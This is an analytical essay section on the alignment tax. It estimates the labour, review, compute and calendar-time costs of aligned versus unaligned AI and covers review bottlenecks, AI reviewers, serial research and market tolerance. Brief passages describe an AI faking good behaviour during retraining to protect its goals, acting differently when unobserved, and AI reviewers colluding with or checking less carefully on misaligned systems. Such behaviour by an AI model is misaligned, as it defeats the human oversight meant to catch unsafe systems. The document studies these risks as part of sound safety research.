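Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), at Anthropic and elsewhere, removed the human labels altogether. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, a pretrained model labels its own training examples. The algorithm starts with a few random labels, typically eight, and searches for a full set in which the model can predict each label from the others. The labels must also satisfy simple rules, such as that two different answers to the same sum can't both be right. The model then trains on these labels.

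The main tests were marking solutions to school mathematics problems, judging whether claims in TruthfulQA are true, and picking the more helpful and harmless of two answers from the Alpaca dataset. The researchers compared the method with four baselines: the pretrained model with a good prompt, commercial chat models, training on correct labels, and training on ordinary human labels. The method easily beat the prompted model, which often did no better than chance, and the commercial chat models.

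| Task | Accuracy with the model's own labels | Accuracy with labels from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct labels) |
| TruthfulQA | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct labels) |
| Alpaca | 68.0% | 65.5% (human labels) |

Wen and colleagues also trained two assistants based on Claude 4 Sonnet. One learned from a reward model trained on high-quality human labels, and the other from a reward model trained on 5,000 pairs of answers labelled by the pretrained Claude. The two scored about equally on average under Anthropic's reward model, though the one trained without human labels did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and coding. *Unsupervised Elicitation*, by Wen, Ankner and colleagues, describes an earlier experiment with the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which the assistant trained without human labels did better overall.

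Whether self-labelling or human labelling is better depends on whether the comparison matches the number of examples or limits human labour. For Claude 4 Sonnet, a reward model trained on 5,000 self-labelled pairs beat one trained on 512 human-labelled pairs by 6%, but lost to one trained on 5,000 human-labelled pairs. Self-labelling is therefore better if the developer can get only 512 human labels, but not if the number of examples is the same.

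The algorithm used more compute, needing between 2.0 and 3.9 rounds of work per label, depending on the task. For Claude's longer examples, the researchers used a version that splits the data into several parts. In each round, it trains a separate model to relabel each part, then trains once more on all the data. With five parts and three rounds, that would take 18 training runs instead of one. The extra compute could be worthwhile if 5,000 expert judgements would cost $86 each, or $430,000 in total, but not if people could label the same examples for a few cents.

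People still have to describe the task and check that the model has understood it. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) classes such methods as semi-supervised when all of training is counted, because the pretrained model has already learned from human data. The method also can't teach a standard that the model doesn't already have. When Wen and colleagues defined the better poem as the one that mentioned the sun, the method did no better than guessing.

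All these experiments compare one way of aligning a model with another. They show that compute can replace human labels in some cases, but they don't measure the overhead compared with an unaligned model.

### Three kinds of human labour

Labelling is only part of the human work that goes into an aligned system. The work falls into three kinds, which grow at different rates:

- One-off research produces the technique, and every later model can use it.
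- Engineering for each model includes adapting the technique, collecting new labels and running tests.
- Review during use means that people check what the system does, often before it takes effect.

If research takes R hours, engineering takes E hours per model, and a developer builds m models that each carry out n tasks, then

labour per task = R/(mn) + E/n + h

where h is the review time for each task. Suppose R is 100,000 hours and E is 20,000 hours, and the developer builds five models that each carry out 10 million tasks. Research and engineering then add about seven seconds each to every task. If each task also needs six minutes of review, review accounts for 96% of the labour. Ten times as much use would reduce the seven seconds to less than one, but the six minutes would stay the same.

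As AI improves, waiting for human review also puts an aligned system at a greater relative disadvantage to an unaligned system that doesn't have to wait. If an aligned AI takes ten actions in an hour of work and each needs 30 seconds of review, review adds five minutes. Later versions do the same work faster, so the same five minutes would be a larger share of the total time.

| Time the AI takes | Time people take to review it | Minutes of review per hour of AI work | Overhead in time |
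|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 5 minutes | 5 | 8% |
| 6 minutes | 5 minutes | 50 | 83% |
| 36 seconds | 5 minutes | 500 | 833% |

In the last row, one AI would keep more than eight reviewers busy, and hiring them would help only if they could work in parallel. Review also adds proportionally more to the cost of work as the price of that work falls. Five minutes of a reviewer's time at $60 an hour costs $5, which adds 10% to the cost of a $50 task and 100% to the cost of a $5 task.

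The example assumes that every action needs the same amount of review, but a better AI may need less. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a reviewer who weighs the time spent checking against the time lost to missed errors. If an error takes an average of five minutes to find and ten minutes to fix, but wastes ten hours if nobody finds it, the best checking time is about 16 minutes per draft when 20% of drafts contain an error and about four when 2% do. Each tenfold fall in the error rate cuts this time by 11.5 minutes, until checking is no longer worthwhile. Each draft therefore needs less review as AI becomes more reliable, but a tenfold increase in the AI's speed could easily outweigh that saving.

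In GDPval, an expert took an average of 404 minutes to do a task and GPT-5 took about 4.5, so the AI was 90 times faster before review. Review took 109 minutes, 24 times as long as producing the draft. Lijo calculates that if experts review every draft, the whole process can be at most 3.6 times faster than an unaided expert, even if every draft is perfect. Patwardhan and colleagues put the speedup at only 1.12 times when the AI gets one attempt and experts redo unsatisfactory drafts from scratch.

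The alignment tax includes only the part of that review that alignment adds. Experts preferred GPT-5's work to a professional's only 39% of the time, so a sensible customer would check an unaligned model's work too. At present, the part added by alignment may be a small share of the total. That share would grow if AI rarely made ordinary mistakes but people still had to check that it wasn't doing something harmful.

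### What one company did when review fell behind

The best current evidence comes from ordinary software review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests, or proposed code changes, that each engineer completed. Using records of 196,212 pull requests and of each developer's use of AI tools, the researchers compared the change in developers' output after they started using AI with the change over the same months among colleagues whose use stayed the same.

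Average output rose from 21.2 to 44.3 pull requests a month. A more cautious estimate of AI's effect is a 46% increase, with company-wide trends explaining the rest. Total pull requests grew 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

| Share of pull requests | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
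| Given a written comment by a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by AI | 19% | 84% |

Closer human review also became slower. The slowest tenth of pull requests with written human comments once took at least 63 hours from start to finish. That threshold peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. The company kept up by sending less code through this kind of review.

This supports the claim that human review becomes a bottleneck when AI speeds up the rest of the work. It also shows that a company under pressure can cut the amount of review per action. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that companies will deploy unverified work because automation gets cheaper while expert checking remains scarce. If an AI is safe only while people check it, a company could keep it competitive by cutting those checks, but the AI would no longer be safe.

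The claim about falling prices has less support. Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending on one of the AI tools rose from $42 to $856 per developer, far faster than output, so spending per pull request rose more than tenfold. Human review may have become a smaller share of the monetary cost of each change.

He and colleagues also found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly. That measure misses security holes, outages and code that will be hard to maintain. The company was also unusually keen on AI and put no limit on its use. Its reviewers were looking mainly for mistakes, so the study provides little evidence about how much review a misaligned system would need.

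### Letting AI do the reviewing

If AI can review its own kind of work, the human minutes in the table above could shrink along with the AI's. The software company has already moved partly in this direction. Compute then replaces human labour, compute gets cheaper as hardware and algorithms improve, and the overhead no longer has to grow.

This assumes that AI reviewers will check thoroughly enough. Lijo tested a Claude model that checked short financial briefs, each with nine figures it could look up. In 40 briefs with a true error rate of 30%, a reviewer that knew the rate let no wrong figures through. When the instructions put the rate at 3%, it looked up about seven fewer figures per brief, and 22.5% of the briefs passed review with a wrong figure. Warning the reviewer that the 3% was unverified barely helped. How carefully an AI reviewer checks may therefore depend on its developer's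 estimate of the risk.

Several AI reviewers may also share blind spots. Three reviewers who each miss 10% of flaws would together miss 0.1% if their errors were independent, but 10% if they all missed the same ones. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) found that pairs of AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a scientific paper 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for pairs of people. This overlap makes it doubtful that their errors are independent, although shared criticisms aren't quite the same as shared mistakes. For alignment, a reviewer must also not share the goals of a misaligned system it is checking.

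The remaining option is to show that a system no longer needs review. Lijo uses the standard statistical rule that checking about 3/q cases and finding no failures gives 95% confidence that the failure rate is below q. That means checking 300 cases for a rate of 1%, but three million for a rate of one in a million, which would take 250,000 hours at five minutes each. The checking would be repeated for each new model but not for each action, so its share of the total would shrink with use, as the share of engineering work does. But the result would be valid only if the model behaved the same way when nobody was checking.

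## Matching wall-clock time

With enough reviewers, a company could finish those 250,000 hours of checking in a month. Other parts of an alignment project can't be sped up this way. A training run has to end before anyone can test the finished model, and the tests have to end before anyone can use the results to fix it. Serial time is the calendar time taken by steps that must happen one after another, however many people or machines are available.

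An aligned system is date-competitive if developers can build it as early as the unaligned baseline, or not much later. If the baseline first reaches some level of performance on date T_B and the aligned system reaches the same level on date T_A, then

delay = T_A − T_B

The tolerance is now a number of days or months. Resources don't appear in this definition, so an aligned system that arrives on the same day as the baseline but takes ten times the compute has a delay of zero.

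### Cheap but late, or prompt but expensive

Kokotajlo separated the two kinds of competitiveness in a footnote to *A dilemma for prosaic AI alignment* (2019), before he published his list of three. He imagines one world where the discoveries behind powerful unsafe AI also let people promptly build equally powerful safe AI, but at a much higher price. In another, safe AI eventually costs about the same as unsafe AI, but for a dangerous period people know how to build only the unsafe kind.

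Kokotajlo worries more about lateness. He doesn't explain why in the footnote, but one reason is that a government or a rich company could pay the higher price in the first world, while in the second there is nothing to buy until somebody makes the missing discovery.

The dilemma starts from a conjecture that the most capable AI will combine the best algorithms, training objectives and data or environments, and that a system that lacks any one of these will be much weaker. Suppose the best known route to general intelligence is to train neural networks on a huge variety of video games, while the safety plan calls for an AI that debates important questions in front of human judges. A developer could train a system from scratch to win debates, but it would learn less than it would have from the games and might never catch up with the baseline. Or the developer could train a system on the games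 and then retrain it to debate. That system would be as capable as the baseline, but it might already have goals of its own and behave well during retraining only to protect them.

Both plans finish later than the baseline. Training from scratch can start on the same day as the baseline but takes longer to reach the same level, while retraining can't start until the baseline exists.

Christiano replied that he usually imagines training both abilities together. The developer maintains an agent and a question-answerer that knows whatever the agent knows, and every training step improves both. This removes the serial step, but it requires that a network that plays the game StarCraft and also answers questions about what it knows be only slightly larger than one that just plays, and that training find it in only slightly more time. Nobody had tested either condition, but Christiano thought the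 first reasonably likely and the second probably true.

In practice, developers mostly chose to retrain, since they align language models in post-training. Kokotajlo later added that this had turned out better than he feared, since pretrained models are probably not agents with goals of their own. His update is about pretraining, though, and developers now also use a great deal of reinforcement learning, which is closer to the video games in his example.

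### Yudkowsky's threshold

Yudkowsky (2017) compares the serial time needed by a careful project and one that cuts corners. If both have the same ideas about how to make AI capable and similar computing resources, he expects the careful project will ordinarily need at least 50% more time or two more years, whichever is less.

Yudkowsky's minimum delay is therefore half the length of the corner-cutting project if that project takes up to four years, and two years if it takes longer. The minimum is one year for a two-year project and two years, or 20%, for a ten-year project. Capping the minimum at two years makes the claim easier to satisfy for long projects. Yudkowsky sets no upper limit on the delay itself.

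He doesn't hold everything equal. The careful project may have more or fewer staff, and its AI may be much less capable than the other project's superintelligence, in which case it would take even longer to reach the same level. The careful project only needs to keep its chance of success above 25%, which is a low standard. A team that wanted 90% would presumably need more time.

Yudkowsky considers a 50% delay normal for engineering that has to be safe or reliable. A space probe that nobody can repair after launch needs unusually thorough testing. By his account, NASA produced almost bug-free code for some projects at 100 times the cost per line, and the developers of OpenBSD, a secure operating system, spent much longer on each feature than looser standards would have required. He also suggests that surgeons would work faster if they were operating on large plants and it were acceptable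 to kill 10% of them.

These analogies make a large delay believable, but they only weakly support the 50% figure. NASA's 100-fold increase is in cost, and a project can sometimes cost more without taking longer. Yudkowsky gives no measured durations for the other cases. Some of them compare different products, such as a rocket with an aeroplane, or nuclear with coal-fired power stations. He also chose fields known for expensive safety work and left out products where safety was a minor addition, such as plugs with fuses.

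Choosing the baseline is also difficult. Yudkowsky observes that rockets would be far cheaper if it didn't matter whether they exploded, but nobody would buy a rocket that explodes. Even a careless manufacturer would do most of the work of preventing explosions, so only the remaining safety work delays a careful one by comparison. Similarly, a careless AI developer would do some alignment work just to make its product follow instructions.

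Yudkowsky also lists delays specific to AI, and these are more persuasive because they identify the steps that take time. A careful team has to build tools for monitoring the system and reject components it can't inspect. It may have to keep its code off rented servers. The team questions the AI at length before letting it act, and when something surprising happens, the team stops to find the cause instead of trying patches until the system runs again. It can't limit these precautions to the dangerous parts, because it doesn't know which parts those are. In his example, a team designing a Space Shuttle can't tell in advance that the O-ring seals will be the part that fails.

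Yudkowsky adds that people underestimate how long projects take. He recalls an experiment in which students' forecasts for the average case were indistinguishable from their forecasts for the best case. But a project that cuts corners also has unpleasant surprises, and if both projects take twice as long as planned, the careful one still takes longer than the other by the same percentage. This argument supports his case only if alignment produces more of the surprises.

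The voluntary delays on record are much shorter. OpenAI's pause in its biggest training run lasted a few weeks. However, OpenAI was not trying to align a superintelligence, and a developer with rivals has reasons to skip some of the precautions on Yudkowsky's list. The 50% figure is a reasonable guess about the project he describes, but it isn't an estimate of how much alignment delays today's models.

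### Work that more people can't shorten

Nate Soares of MIRI uses invented numbers to show why labour and time are not interchangeable. In his example, aligning AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 come in five-year pieces that different people can work on at once, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 come in four chunks that each take 25 years from start to finish.

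A team of 184 people has enough labour to do 1,000 person-years of work in less than five and a half years. It still needs 25 years, because four people are working through the long chunks after the other 180 have run out of work, and hiring another thousand researchers would not shorten that time.

Now suppose AGI is 26 years away, which leaves one year to spare. A research project completes all 900 person-years of parallel work immediately, but also makes AGI arrive two years sooner. It has done 90% of the labour, yet alignment now finishes a year too late. Soares uses this example to criticise researchers who justify work that makes AI more capable by saying it helps alignment even more.

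He expects theoretical work to be the most serial. Scientific fields often develop around slightly wrong concepts, and it can take a new generation, trained on those concepts but not attached to them, to find better ones. If alignment needs three such rounds, a huge effort in the last five years before AGI would not be enough. Studying how existing models behave is much easier to divide among many people.

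The example assumes that alignment contains long serial chunks, which is disputed. If practical methods are good enough, alignment may be closer to engineering, which countries have greatly accelerated in wartime by adding people and money. Developers might also align each generation of AI just well enough to get its help with the next, and never need the complete theory.

Whether aligned AI is date-competitive also depends on how much serial work the baseline needs. If inventing unaligned AGI itself takes 20 years of serial work and both efforts start together, the aligned version arrives five years after the unaligned one, not 25. If unaligned AGI needs only larger versions of existing systems, the delay could be nearly the full 25 years. Each year of serial alignment research done before work on the baseline begins also reduces the delay by a year.

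AI may now be shortening the chunks. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. In a July note on the report, Thomas Kwa of METR (2026) calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled each researcher's effective output. He assumed that a line of code was as valuable as before and that standard economic models apply. Others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

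The main doubt is about work other than coding. If that work used to take half of a researcher's time and can't be done any faster, even instant coding could only double their output. A strict bottleneck of this kind should also have kept the amount of useful code from more than doubling. The eightfold rise therefore suggests that either the bottleneck isn't strict or much of the extra code adds little. One reader of Kwa's note favoured the second explanation, saying that teams can test more product ideas but find good ones about as often as before.

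The same reasoning applies to Soares's chunks. If coding makes up a share β of a 25-year chunk and AI makes it s times faster, then

new length = 25 × (1 − β + β/s)

An eightfold speedup in coding would shorten the chunk to about 14 years if half of it is coding, but only to 23 years if a tenth is. AI has to help with the thinking as well to shorten theoretical work much more. If AI speeds up the unaligned project equally, the delay falls in years but stays the same as a percentage, so aligned AI catches up only if its own serial work speeds up more than the unaligned project does.

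### Converting overhead into delay

When the obstacle is compute, not missing ideas, a developer can estimate the delay from the overhead. Suppose the baseline reaches some level of performance today with compute F, and the aligned system needs k times as much. Write g for yearly growth in effective compute, which combines raw operations with better algorithms. If better algorithms are the only source of growth, then after d years the aligned system needs only kF/g^d. It reaches the baseline's level with the original budget when that equals F, so

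years of delay = ln(k) / ln(g)

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* provides the sixfold yearly gain from algorithms used for g. It also estimates that the capability of the best models grows by 0.55 units a year on its scale. Algorithms alone would supply about 0.3 of those units, and rising training compute accounts for the rest. Together they imply that effective compute grows about 26-fold a year.

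| Overhead | k | Delay with better algorithms only (g = 6) | Delay with growing compute as well (g = 26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 19 days | 11 days |
| 50% | 1.5 | 2.7 months | 1.5 months |
| 100% | 2 | 4.6 months | 2.5 months |
| 900% | 10 | 15 months | 8 months |

The first delay column is for a developer with a fixed compute budget, and the second is for one whose budget grows as fast as the industry's. The delay grows with the logarithm of the overhead, so very large overheads produce only moderately long delays. The weight-sparse transformers, which need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute, would be 2.6 to 3.9 years late at g = 6.

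The formula can also convert a lag into an overhead, with k = g^d. At g = 6, a three-month lag is equivalent to an overhead of about 57%, because 6^0.25 is about 1.57.

All these figures depend heavily on g, which is very uncertain. To separate the effect of algorithms from that of compute, the researchers needed families of models trained with the same methods at different sizes, and they had only three. The LLaMA 2 models imply a fourfold yearly gain and the LLaMA 3.1 models a 20-fold gain. Doubling the required compute would cause a delay of six months at the first rate and less than three months at the second. Across all three families, the estimates of g run from 1 to 50. If g is 1, algorithms don't improve and a developer with a fixed budget never catches up.

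The formula also assumes that new algorithms help the aligned system as much as the baseline, so k stays the same. But k may change with scale, as some algorithmic gains do. The formula further assumes smooth progress, but progress comes in steps. A 19-day delay could matter a great deal if a rival releases a much better model in that time, or not at all if nobody releases anything.

A developer often has faster options than waiting for better algorithms. If it has k times the baseline's compute on the first day, it can cover the overhead immediately and avoid the delay. It can also train for longer on the same machines. A 10% overhead adds nine days to a 90-day training run, compared with the 19 days of waiting in the table. A 100% overhead adds 90 days instead of 141. For a 90-day run at g = 6, training for longer is faster than waiting if the aligned system needs less than about four times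 the baseline's compute.

Finally, the formula assumes that the technique already exists. If researchers discover it y years after the baseline appears, algorithms will have been improving in the meantime, so

delay = the larger of y and ln(k)/ln(g)

A technique that doubles the compute requirement but arrives a year late is therefore one year late in total, not 16 or 17 months. By the time it arrives, better algorithms have more than offset the extra compute. In this scenario, safe AI is late even though its compute overhead is small, and reducing that overhead further wouldn't make it arrive any earlier.

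### How large a lag rivals already have

Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are usually behind the best closed models, whose parameters companies keep private. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag by counting back from the date an open-weight model's parameters became public to the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as well on an index of many benchmarks.

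Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, was 64 days behind when its parameters came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because 29 more days had passed and its score hadn't changed. Anyone claiming date-competitiveness therefore has to say whether they measured the lag at release or later. Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind on 3 December.

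Other measurements give longer lags. Epoch AI puts the average since January 2026 at four months on its own capability index. *How far behind are open models?*, which uses 17 benchmarks, finds a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on tests with private questions. A model may do better on public tests because its developer has trained on similar questions, so the private tests may be the fairer comparison.

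The last column below converts each lag into an overhead at g = 6.

| Measurement | Lag | Equivalent overhead |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro at release | 64 days | 37% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro on 3 December | 93 days | 58% |
| Epoch AI's average | 4 months | 82% |
| Amazon Ergo on 3 December | 177 days | 138% |
| 17 benchmarks, public tests | 4–6 months | 82–145% |
| 17 benchmarks, private tests | 8–10 months | 230–345% |

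These overheads show roughly how much extra compute the leading closed developer could devote to alignment before an open-weight rival caught up. They are not alignment taxes, since open-weight developers are behind for many reasons. Going by Kimi's lag at release, an additional alignment technique that raised compute requirements by 30% would leave the leader slightly ahead, but one that raised them by 50% would not. Going by the private tests, the leader could more than triple its compute requirement and stay ahead.

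The leader's real margin is probably larger than the 37% in the top row. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, which his method can't detect. A delay by the leader might also slow open-weight developers who learn from its products. But the leader's closest rivals are usually other closed developers, and the margin over them may be much smaller.

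### What faster progress does to a delay

The growth rate g may have risen sharply at one company. METR, which had 11 weeks of access to internal data, concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considers a speedup of anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times plausible and attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* also reports.

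If capability grows with the logarithm of effective compute, doubling the pace doubles ln(g), and g rises from 6 to 36. (g would be higher if rising compute supplied part of the earlier pace, because algorithms would then have had to more than double their contribution.) The rise to 36 halves every delay caused by a compute overhead. A 10% overhead takes about 10 days to make up instead of 19, and a doubled compute requirement takes 2.3 months instead of 4.6.

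A delay of fixed length sets a developer back further as progress speeds up. Three months of safety testing used to put a developer as far behind as a 57% overhead would. At the doubled pace, it is equivalent to a 145% overhead. The figure could be anywhere from 79% to 283% within METR's plausible range. Faster progress therefore gives developers more reason to choose a technique that uses more compute over one that takes more calendar time, except when AI can shorten the testing at the same rate.

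The evidence for the doubling is incomplete. Anthropic redacted most of the material that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell by how much. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method of analysis, and falls to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included. At 1.4 times, a three-month delay equals an overhead of 87%.

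Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers. AI may speed up research on such tasks more than the theoretical work that Soares expects alignment to need. If so, the baseline would arrive sooner while the serial part of alignment took nearly as long as before, so the delay would grow.

If Anthropic has accelerated and its rivals have not, the calculation needs a different value of g for each. Anthropic's recovery from a compute overhead depends on its own pace, so doubling its compute requirement would delay it by 2.3 months. If it stopped for three months, the amount it fell behind would depend on its rivals' pace, and at g = 6 their effective compute would grow by 57% in that time rather than 145%.

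## How much extra cost still counts as competitive

After a developer has worked out its overhead or delay, it still has to decide whether that is small enough. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* calls the two extremes No Tax, where an aligned system performs as well as an unaligned one, and Max Tax, where alignment takes away all of the system's performance.

These extremes suggest a scale from 0% to 100%, which works only if the percentage is a share of a total. If alignment takes a share s of everything a developer spends, then

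overhead = s/(1 − s)

A 10% share is an overhead of about 11%, and a 50% share is an overhead of 100%. As the share approaches 100%, the overhead grows without limit. People use "a 100% tax" for both a 100% overhead and a 100% share, so it can mean either that an aligned system needs twice the resources or that no amount of resources is enough to build one.

Proposals for a tolerance between the extremes are mostly of four kinds:

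- No overhead means that the aligned system matches the baseline without any extra resources.
- A fixed amount of extra work stays the same however large the system becomes.
- A fixed percentage lets the extra cost grow in proportion to the total.
- Sublinear overhead can also grow, but more slowly than the total, so its share shrinks towards zero.

The phrase "nearly as efficient" in Christiano's slides is vaguer, since it comes with no number.

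### From a fixed amount to a shrinking share

Christiano told Wei Dai that he wanted a way to turn any AI into an aligned one, and he first asked that it take only "O(1) work". This notation describes how fast something grows. Work is O(n) if, once n is large, it never exceeds some constant multiple of n. Work that is O(1) never exceeds some constant, however large n becomes. The constant can be enormous, so a technique that always takes a million hours is still O(1).

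Dai asked "relative to what variable?" and suggested using the work that went into building the original AI. The choice matters because the same amount of labour can be constant relative to one variable and grow with another. Suppose a technique takes 2,000 hours of engineering per model, whatever the model's size, and five minutes of human review per action. The total labour is O(1) relative to training compute but grows linearly with the number of actions.

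Dai assumed this reading when objecting that no method could align every AI with a fixed amount of extra work. One likely reason is that a more complicated AI has more behaviour to check. Christiano conceded that requiring O(1) extra effort was too strong, and said he was not hoping to get alignment without extra effort. He asked instead for extra effort that was sublinear in the effort invested in the underlying research project, which specified what the extra effort should be measured against.

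The cost of developing InstructGPT was fairly close to a fixed amount that didn't depend on the size of the model. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* gives Leike's rough guess that it cost 5–20% as much as developing GPT-3, and that a model ten times larger or smaller would have needed a similar effort. For a model that cost ten times as much to develop, the same work would add only 0.5–2%. But Leike gives reasons to expect the amount to grow. Companies can justify larger alignment teams for more expensive models, and today's techniques will stop working once models do tasks that people struggle to evaluate.

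### What the sublinear test measures

Write R for the total resources that go into a system and a(R) for the part that alignment takes. The overhead is sublinear if

a(R)/R → 0 as R → ∞

Alignment's share eventually falls below any positive percentage and stays below it, even though the amount a(R) can keep rising.

Suppose alignment takes 10% of the total today, and R then grows 10,000-fold. If a(R) grows as R^p, the new share is

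10% × 10,000^(p − 1)

| How the alignment work grows | Share today | Share after 10,000-fold growth | Sublinear? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all (p = 0) | 10% | 0.001% | Yes |
| As R^0.8 | 10% | 1.6% | Yes |
| As R | 10% | 10% | No |
| As R^1.1 | 10% | 25% | No |

If R is effective compute and grows 26-fold a year, it will increase 10,000-fold in just under three years. A technique with p = 0.8 and one with p = 1.1 look identical today, but after that increase one would use about 16 times as large a share of the total as the other.

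Whether p is above or below 1 could also matter for policy. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax* models a race between developers who divide their spending between safety and performance. When the developers are identical, cheaper compute makes them safer if and only if spending more on both safety and performance raises safety relative to performance. If safety instead needs a growing share of compute as AI improves, more expensive compute is likely to improve safety.

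There is little evidence about p for real alignment techniques. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) collects conflicting earlier findings on how the alignment tax changes with model size. One study found a tax in models below about 10 billion parameters and a gain at 13 billion and 52 billion. Another found that the tax on Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, didn't depend on size. Estimating p from these studies would require converting the performance losses they measured into resources. Parameter count is also a poor substitute for R, because developers usually train larger models on more data.

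Better measurements couldn't completely settle whether a technique passes the sublinear test, because the test concerns a limit that no developer will reach. For example, a technique might use 10% of R today, with one part that always uses 2% of R and another that uses 8% now and grows as R^0.8. After R grows tenfold, the technique would use about 7.0% of R. A technique that also starts at 10%, but whose entire resource use grows as R^0.8, would use 6.3%. An experiment could easily miss that difference, yet the first technique fails the test because its share never falls below 2%.

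Christiano's standard counts permanent running overhead, which is common, as well as alignment research. A second model that checks every answer and adds a constant 5% to inference compute therefore doesn't meet the standard, however little research it took to develop.

### A share that shrinks too late

Many developers would accept a technique that always took 5% of their resources, although it fails the sublinear test. They would probably reject one that takes 90% today, even if it passes the test because its resource use grows only as R^0.8.

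| Growth in total resources from today | Share taken by the constant technique | Share taken by the sublinear technique |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 90% |
| 100-fold | 5% | 36% |
| 10,000-fold | 5% | 14% |
| 1.9 million-fold | 5% | 5% |

If AI becomes dangerous after 100-fold growth, a developer using the sublinear technique would have to devote over a third of its resources to alignment when it most needed to keep up with rivals. The technique wouldn't require fewer resources than the other one until the developer's resources had grown by a factor of nearly two million.

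*Safety tax functions* (Cotton-Barratt, 2024) treats the safety tax as a curve that varies with how capable a technology is, and measures it as total spending on safety so far divided by total spending on capabilities. Some problems have a solution that costs almost nothing to apply once someone has found it, such as using fire-resistant materials in buildings. Others, like computer security, need continuing work because each advance creates new ways to attack. Many problems are a mixture. For example, error-correcting codes solved the problem of sending messages over noisy lines, but they make every message slightly longer.

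Cotton-Barratt expects the curve to peak somewhere in the middle. A weak technology needs little safety work, and a mature one needs only the routine precautions that researchers have already worked out. In between, developers have to do the research to discover precautions as well as take them. For AI, he thinks the peak will probably come when systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent.

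He guesses that whether people can coordinate to accept the tax depends most on the height of this peak, then on how suddenly it arrives and how long it lasts, and least on the tax's eventual level. The sublinear test measures only the eventual level, so a technique can pass it even if its tax at the peak is too high for people to accept.

A sudden peak in the required safety tax can be harder to pay for than its height suggests. Suppose a developer has spent 100 units on capabilities and 5 on safety, and the required tax doubles from 5% to 10% as its capability spending rises to 110. Its safety spending must then rise to 11, so it has to spend 6 more units on safety while spending 10 more on capabilities. The tax is 60% of the new capability spending, although it is only 10% of the total.

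The required tax also depends on how much risk people accept. Cotton-Barratt draws a separate curve for each level of risk, and expects the curves to be far apart when nobody knows how hard the safety problem is. A claim that a 10% tax is enough is therefore incomplete unless it includes the remaining chance of disaster.

### What a market will bear

Leike argues that even a 10% tax might be prohibitive for a company selling access to a language model. Because switching providers is easy, a company that charges 10% more than its competitors could lose many customers in the long run.

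*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) partially tests this with data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to many models. Several companies often run the same open model and charge different prices for it. The paper compares these companies day by day and estimates a price elasticity of −1.11, meaning that a 1% higher price goes with about 1.1% less use.

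At that rate, a company that raised its price by 10% would sell about 10% fewer tokens, and its revenue would fall by only 1%. If it had a 20% profit margin and its cost per token also rose by 10%, its profit would fall by 1% too. If it kept its price the same despite the higher cost, it would lose 40% of its profit.

This makes a 10% tax look survivable, but the estimate covers only short-run responses, and Leike's claim is about the long run. If customers always responded so weakly to price, a company could maximise its profit by charging about ten times its running costs, which is hard to believe in a market where more than 20 companies sometimes sell the same model. OpenRouter's software also chooses the provider for some customers, so the estimate doesn't reflect only customers' preferences.

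Customers tolerate much larger price differences between different models. Demirer and colleagues found that open models were about 90% cheaper than closed models with similar benchmark scores, yet closed models still handled most tokens. This may be because the benchmarks miss differences in quality, or because customers worried about privacy and support.

Customers were quicker to move to newer models. The ten most popular models in December 2025 accounted for about 60% of use, and none of them existed in February. Many customers may therefore mind a loss of quality more than a similar rise in price. If so, a developer whose alignment technique weakens its model would often do better to restore the lost performance with more compute and charge customers for that compute. The opposite may be true for translation and trivia, where customers mostly chose cheaper and less capable models.

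A developer's tolerance also depends on how much of its lead it can safely lose. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* describes a developer with a limited safety budget, meaning the amount of usefulness it is willing or able to give up. The budget may be limited because a competitor is a year behind and the developer thinks letting that competitor catch up would be disastrous. Or the developer may care little about the risk and give up only as much as its worried employees can bargain for.

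A developer with such a budget would choose the safety measures that reduce risk most for their cost, so the tolerance applies to their combined cost. Suppose the budget is 10%. One measure costs 2% and cuts the chance of disaster by 4 percentage points, another costs 6% and cuts it by 6 points, and a third costs 5% and cuts it by 3 points. The developer adopts the first two, which cost 8% together. The remaining 2% can't cover the third, so the developer rejects it even though it costs less than the second.

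Redwood Research warns that this model fails when the pressure comes from people with other priorities, such as regulators or the public. A company will then adopt whatever satisfies them, which may be a measure that is easy to explain and check. The company might accept a 10% overhead for a popular safeguard and refuse a 2% overhead for a more effective one that nobody outside the company understands.

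### When the AI does alignment research

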